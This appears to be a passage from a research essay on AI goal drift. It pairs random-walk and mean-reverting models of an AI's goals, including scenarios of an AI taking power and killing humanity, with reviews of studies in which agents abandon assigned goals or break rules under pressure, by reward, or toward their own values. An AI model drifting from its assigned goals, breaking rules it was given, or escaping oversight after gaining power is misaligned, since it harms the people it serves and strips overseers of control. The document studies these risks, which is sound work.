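Starting well inside the survivable region helps a great deal at first. Suppose the AI's goals start at a distance of 3 from the boundary, with the same σ, θ and h as before and steps that follow a bell curve. In the mean-reverting model, the starting point is also the fixed point. The table gives the approximate chance that the goals have never left the survivable region.

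| Model | After 10,000 steps | After a million steps | Ever after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 24% | 2% | 0 |
| Mean-reverting process | 98% | 23% | 0 |
| Walk that may freeze | 99% | 99% | 99% |

A random walk will eventually leave the survivable region, however deep inside it starts, so a large region does not protect people from endless drift. A pull toward a safe point greatly delays the exit, and the delay grows very quickly with the point's depth. The average wait is a few hundred steps if the fixed point is 1 inside the boundary, over half a million if it is 3 inside, and trillions if it is 5 inside. But if random steps can be any size, an unlucky run of them will eventually overcome the pull. If no random step could move the goals outward by more than 0.02, the goals could never get more than 2 from the fixed point, and people would be safe.

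Only the walk that may freeze gives people a real chance of surviving for good without such a limit. Even an AI that starts at the edge has a √h chance of freezing before it leaves, which is 10% when h is 1% and 0.1% when h is one in a million.

### Whether drift would come in time

If an AI's goals drift and become kind only after humans are dead, the change cannot help them unless the AI recreates people from stored brain scans. It would need to have kept those scans while it did not care about people.

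If an AI's goals are outside the survivable region when it takes power, humans survive only if the goals drift inside before it kills everyone. Suppose they start 3 outside the boundary, with σ still 0.1, and the AI would take a year to kill everyone. If its goals take one step a day, the chance that they enter the region in time is about 11%. If they take one step a month, the chance is less than one in 10¹⁷. The goals also have to stay inside from then on.

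Fast drift gives people a small and temporary hope if the AI's goals start out fatal, but it endangers people whom the AI would otherwise have spared. If the goals start at a distance of 3 inside the survivable boundary and take one step a day, they have an 11% chance of leaving within a year and a 61% chance of leaving within ten years.

Drift before the takeover is less dangerous, because a weak AI cannot kill everyone and people may still be able to correct it. The distance between its goals and human values when it gains power matters more. Suppose human oversight has kept that distance at about 7, as in the mean-reverting example. If oversight ends with the takeover and the goals then drift freely, they will typically be 12 away after 100 steps and 100 away after 10,000. If the AI instead freezes its goals when it takes power, they stay 7 away, and people live if a goal at that distance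 is survivable.

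## Does the drift measured in today's AI agents look random?

Since 2025, researchers have measured how far AI agents stray from their assigned goals over time. Most of the drift they found had a direction, set by the agent's situation or by tendencies it already had. But their runs were short, and they measured behaviour, which can change while terminal goals stay the same.

### How to tell the models apart

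A random walk, a pull toward a fixed point, a process that stops, and directed drift, in which goals move steadily one way, produce different patterns in data. One way to tell them apart is to average the squared distance from the start over many runs. If this average is 1 after one step, then after a hundred steps it will be about 100 for a random walk and 10,000 for directed drift. Comparing separate runs from the same starting point also helps.

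| Kind of drift | Squared distance from the start | Average position over many runs | Separate runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk | grows in proportion to time | stays at the start | keep spreading apart |
| Pull toward a fixed point | levels off | moves to the fixed point | end up around the same point |
| Directed drift | grows with the square of time | moves steadily one way | move the same way |
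| Walk that stops | levels off | stays at the start | freeze in different places |

Another test is to plot each change against the position just before it. In a random walk, the next change does not depend on the current position, so a line fitted to the plot should be flat. A pull toward a fixed value makes the line slope down, because positions above that value tend to fall and positions below it tend to rise.

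### A test for a pull

*Drift No More?* fitted such lines to language models. In one task, a model had to keep rewriting a passage as three formal bullet points while a user asked for a more conversational tone, then a personal anecdote, and so on. At each of eight turns, the researchers measured how far the model's next-token probabilities diverged from those of GPT-4.1, their standard for sticking to the task. The divergence fluctuated around a different level for each model and did not keep growing.

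The slopes for two Llama models were −1.05 and −1.43, which the paper interprets as a restoring force. But a slope of −1 means that the next value doesn't depend on the present one, so the results look more like scatter around a fixed level than slow drift that something corrects. The eight turns also give only seven changes to fit, and a pure random walk that short typically gives a slope of around −0.5, because the fit compares each value with the average of the same few values. When the researchers reminded the smaller Llama model of its task, its slope was −2.44. Taken literally, this means that each deviation leads to a larger one on the other side, so the divergence would never settle. The study is good evidence that this kind of drift stays bounded for eight turns, but weak evidence about what bounds it.

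### Agents under pressure

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, put four models from 2024 in charge of a simulated investment fund. They gave each agent the goal of either maximizing profits or minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Over 30 trading quarters, emails and news articles pushed it toward the other goal without ordering it to switch.

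The score for drift through action is how much less of its budget an agent spends on companies that fit its goal than an agent under no pressure does. If the agent under no pressure spends 80% on such companies and the other spends 60%, the score is 0.2. Drift through inaction means failing to sell investments that don't fit the goal. In some runs, the agent first had to pursue profit as a temporary step and then return to cutting emissions. If 30% of its final portfolio is still in high-emission companies, compared with 5% for the agent under no pressure, its score for inaction is 0.25.

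Agents drifted toward whichever goal the messages favoured. When the instructions only stated the goal, drift scores for action ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 if the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 if it was low emissions. Random drift can't explain the highest scores, which were above 0.9 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. A share that wandered at random between 0% and 100% would average 50% in the long run, so the average score would not exceed 0.5.

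Low scores are harder to interpret because the scoring counts any drift toward the assigned goal as zero, so even pure noise gives a positive average. If an agent's difference from the baseline varied around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1, its average score would be 0.04. Arike and colleagues defend the scoring rule by arguing that only drift away from the goal is a safety concern and that drift toward it was uncommon.

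Arike and colleagues' *Technical Report* (2025) on the same experiments looked for the cause of the drift. When the researchers replaced the temporary first phase with one long message repeating a single token, agents drifted much less, so distance from the original instructions was not the main cause. When they replaced the agent's own past replies with random strings, the agent drifted more as the number of these replies grew. Agents seem to continue whatever pattern their record contains, although most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant.

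Models released in 2025 resist the same pressure much better. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) found almost no drift in them over 30 quarters. They then had each model take over a fund from the older GPT-4o mini, which had already drifted for 30 quarters, and run it for ten more. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash adopted the drift. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the assigned goal, and most of the others varied widely from run to run.

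A model's own record can have the same effect. After a model had pursued profit for 15 quarters, the researchers changed the goal in its original instructions to low emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal, but the version of Sonnet that reasons before answering usually switched. The effect also depends on the task, since most agents told to put insured patients first in an emergency room returned to that goal after a record of drifting from it.

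### Drift toward existing values

If drift were random, it should not depend on which of two opposing values an agent's instructions favour. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) tested this with three models in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*. Each agent worked through 12 programming tasks under a rule that favoured one value over another, for example by requiring it to keep full user records for accuracy instead of anonymizing them. In half of the experiments, comments in the code argued against the rule. The researchers ran each combination ten times.

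GPT-5 mini followed the rule to keep full records when no comments opposed it, but broke it nearly every time when comments appealed to privacy. When the rule required anonymity and the comments argued for accuracy, it hardly ever broke the rule. It followed a rule that put speed above security at first, but by the ninth task it was breaking that rule in all ten runs. If each run had an even chance of breaking the rule, all ten would break it only about once in a thousand times. The tasks came in random order, so the increase was not due to harder tasks coming later.

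Saebo and colleagues conclude that agents readily abandon rules that oppose their strongly held values and keep rules that match those values. Grok Code Fast 1 drifted the other way on privacy, giving up anonymity when comments argued for accuracy, so the direction of drift depends on the model. The study covers only safety-related values, in small programs that force a choice between two options.

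This kind of drift brings an agent's behaviour closer to values it already has. That would help people if training had given the agent good values, but if its values were very unlike human ones, the same drift could weaken the rules that restrained it.

### Simulated societies

In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) gave 1,238 simulated people the backgrounds and values of real participants in the World Values Survey. Each took part in about six conversations on topics such as the retirement age or water limits for farmers, and carried a summary of earlier conversations into later ones. An AI judge rated their values on two scales, one from traditional to secular and the other from concern with survival to concern with self-expression.

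By the stricter of two standards, values drifted in only 1.9% of the simulated people with GPT-4o, 3.9% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 6.4% with Gemma 4. These figures probably understate the drift, because the measure compares each person's first two conversations with that person's whole history, which includes those two.

Yet the population ended up far from its assigned values. The share of people who were both traditional and concerned with survival was 10.3% in the assigned profiles, but 18.4%, 37.2% and 39.2% in the three models' final ratings. The share with balanced values on both scales fell from 19.8% to 13.0%, 7.7% and 6.6%. Most of this gap came from the models' own tendencies rather than from drift over time, because more than half of the simulated people already failed to express their assigned values in their first two conversations. Some rare combinations of values also became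 more common, so the population did not converge on a single set of values. But random errors would not have made the traditional, survival-focused combination more common in all three models.

### Models left to themselves

In many of these experiments, the researchers pushed the model in a direction they chose. But when a model talks to a copy of itself with hardly any instructions, the conversations still tend to settle into recurring states, even though nobody is steering them. Anthropic reported in 2025 that more than 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 went from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to exchanges of symbols, a pattern it called "spiritual bliss". In Asterisk's *Claude Finds God*, an interview about this finding, one of the researchers said he had expected that reaching this state would take much more steering.

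Different models settle into different states. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, an unofficial summary of later tests by Anthropic, reports that Claude Sonnet 4 most often discussed consciousness (in about 72% of conversations), while Claude Haiku 4.5 most often discussed the conversation itself (about 50%). The forum post *models have some pretty funny attractor states* describes copies of GPT-5.2 that start designing and building things. *The Claude Bliss Attractor* suggests that a bias barely noticeable in a single reply grows when a model keeps building on its own output. If each turn made a theme 10% stronger, the theme would be about 17 times as strong after 30 turns.

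Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, studied this more systematically by having models discuss 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. They converted each reply into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning. The conversations began in a shared region and moved apart, each toward a region typical of its model, and repeated runs ended in similar places. They also report a separation score above 1 for every model, but this adds no evidence that the models differ, since two models with identical end points would score 2. When the models were not assigned sides, their stated opinions settled at different levels and did not become steadily more extreme.

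The end state also depends partly on the model's conversation partner. When Ko and Geiping paired different models, Claude Haiku moved on average about 27% of the way toward the region its partner reached alone, and GPT-4.1 nano moved about 67%.

Training a model on its own output gives the clearest sign of a common fixed point. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) did this with Llama 2 for ten generations. The changes shrank in later generations, and five runs with different random seeds became more alike, whereas random walks would have spread apart. A measure of the difference between the runs fell from 0.042 to 0.019. However, the study measured features of language such as word order, not values.

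*When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) looked at values more directly, by having models repeatedly rewrite their own prompts in 54 runs. Some values, including clarity, curiosity and honesty, appeared in most runs of every model. These values were already in the first prompt each model wrote, so they did not come from repeated revision.

Rewards can also set the direction of drift. *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) describes agents that learn from a memory of their past actions and results. If breaking a rule repeatedly earns them more reward than following it, they gradually shift toward breaking it. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) reports that Shao and colleagues found self-training makes models refuse fewer unsafe requests. That drift looks directed too, but random changes to a model's weights also tend to reduce refusal.

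A few agents do seem to enter a state they can't leave. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) recounts that in Vending-Bench, a test in which agents run a simulated vending-machine business, every model had some runs that fell into a "meltdown" loop and rarely recovered. These agents lost track of their business, which is closer to breaking down than to permanently adopting a new goal.

### From behaviour to terminal goals

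Most of these results concern how a model behaves when given a particular text. *Agent Drift* (2026) stresses that agents can drift without any change to their weights. A fresh copy with the same weights and an empty record should behave as the original did at the start. An agent that buys the wrong shares after 30 quarters of persuasive emails may therefore still have the same ultimate goals. Arike and colleagues studied only goals given in prompts, and they say that goals acquired in training might behave differently.

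Short experiments can also miss a steady push that would outweigh random movement over a longer run. Suppose each step combines a random movement with a steady push one-tenth as large. The push contributes more than the random movement to the squared distance from the starting point only after about a hundred steps. Most of the experiments with agents and conversations lasted fewer than 50 steps, so they could detect strong pushes but would probably miss weak ones.

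Slow random drift could also escape notice. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes work by Lam and colleagues that models drift as random diffusion driven by an agent's varied experiences. In their simulations, behaviour changed substantially after about 1,000 interactions, a figure the survey treats as a rough estimate. Because the model assumes diffusion, it is not evidence that real agents drift that way.

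Experimenters also decide in advance what to measure. The investment study tracks a single choice between profit and emissions, and the simulated societies are measured on two scales. If an agent's goals were also drifting at random in thousands of other ways, these tests would not detect it. A better test would put agents under no pressure and track hundreds of their choices over thousands of steps.

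The researchers supplied the instructions, chose the tasks and decided when each run ended, and none of these systems was modifying itself without human oversight. A powerful AI that chose its own training data and designed its own successors would create much of the context that directs its drift, and no experiment has yet tested how such an AI would drift.
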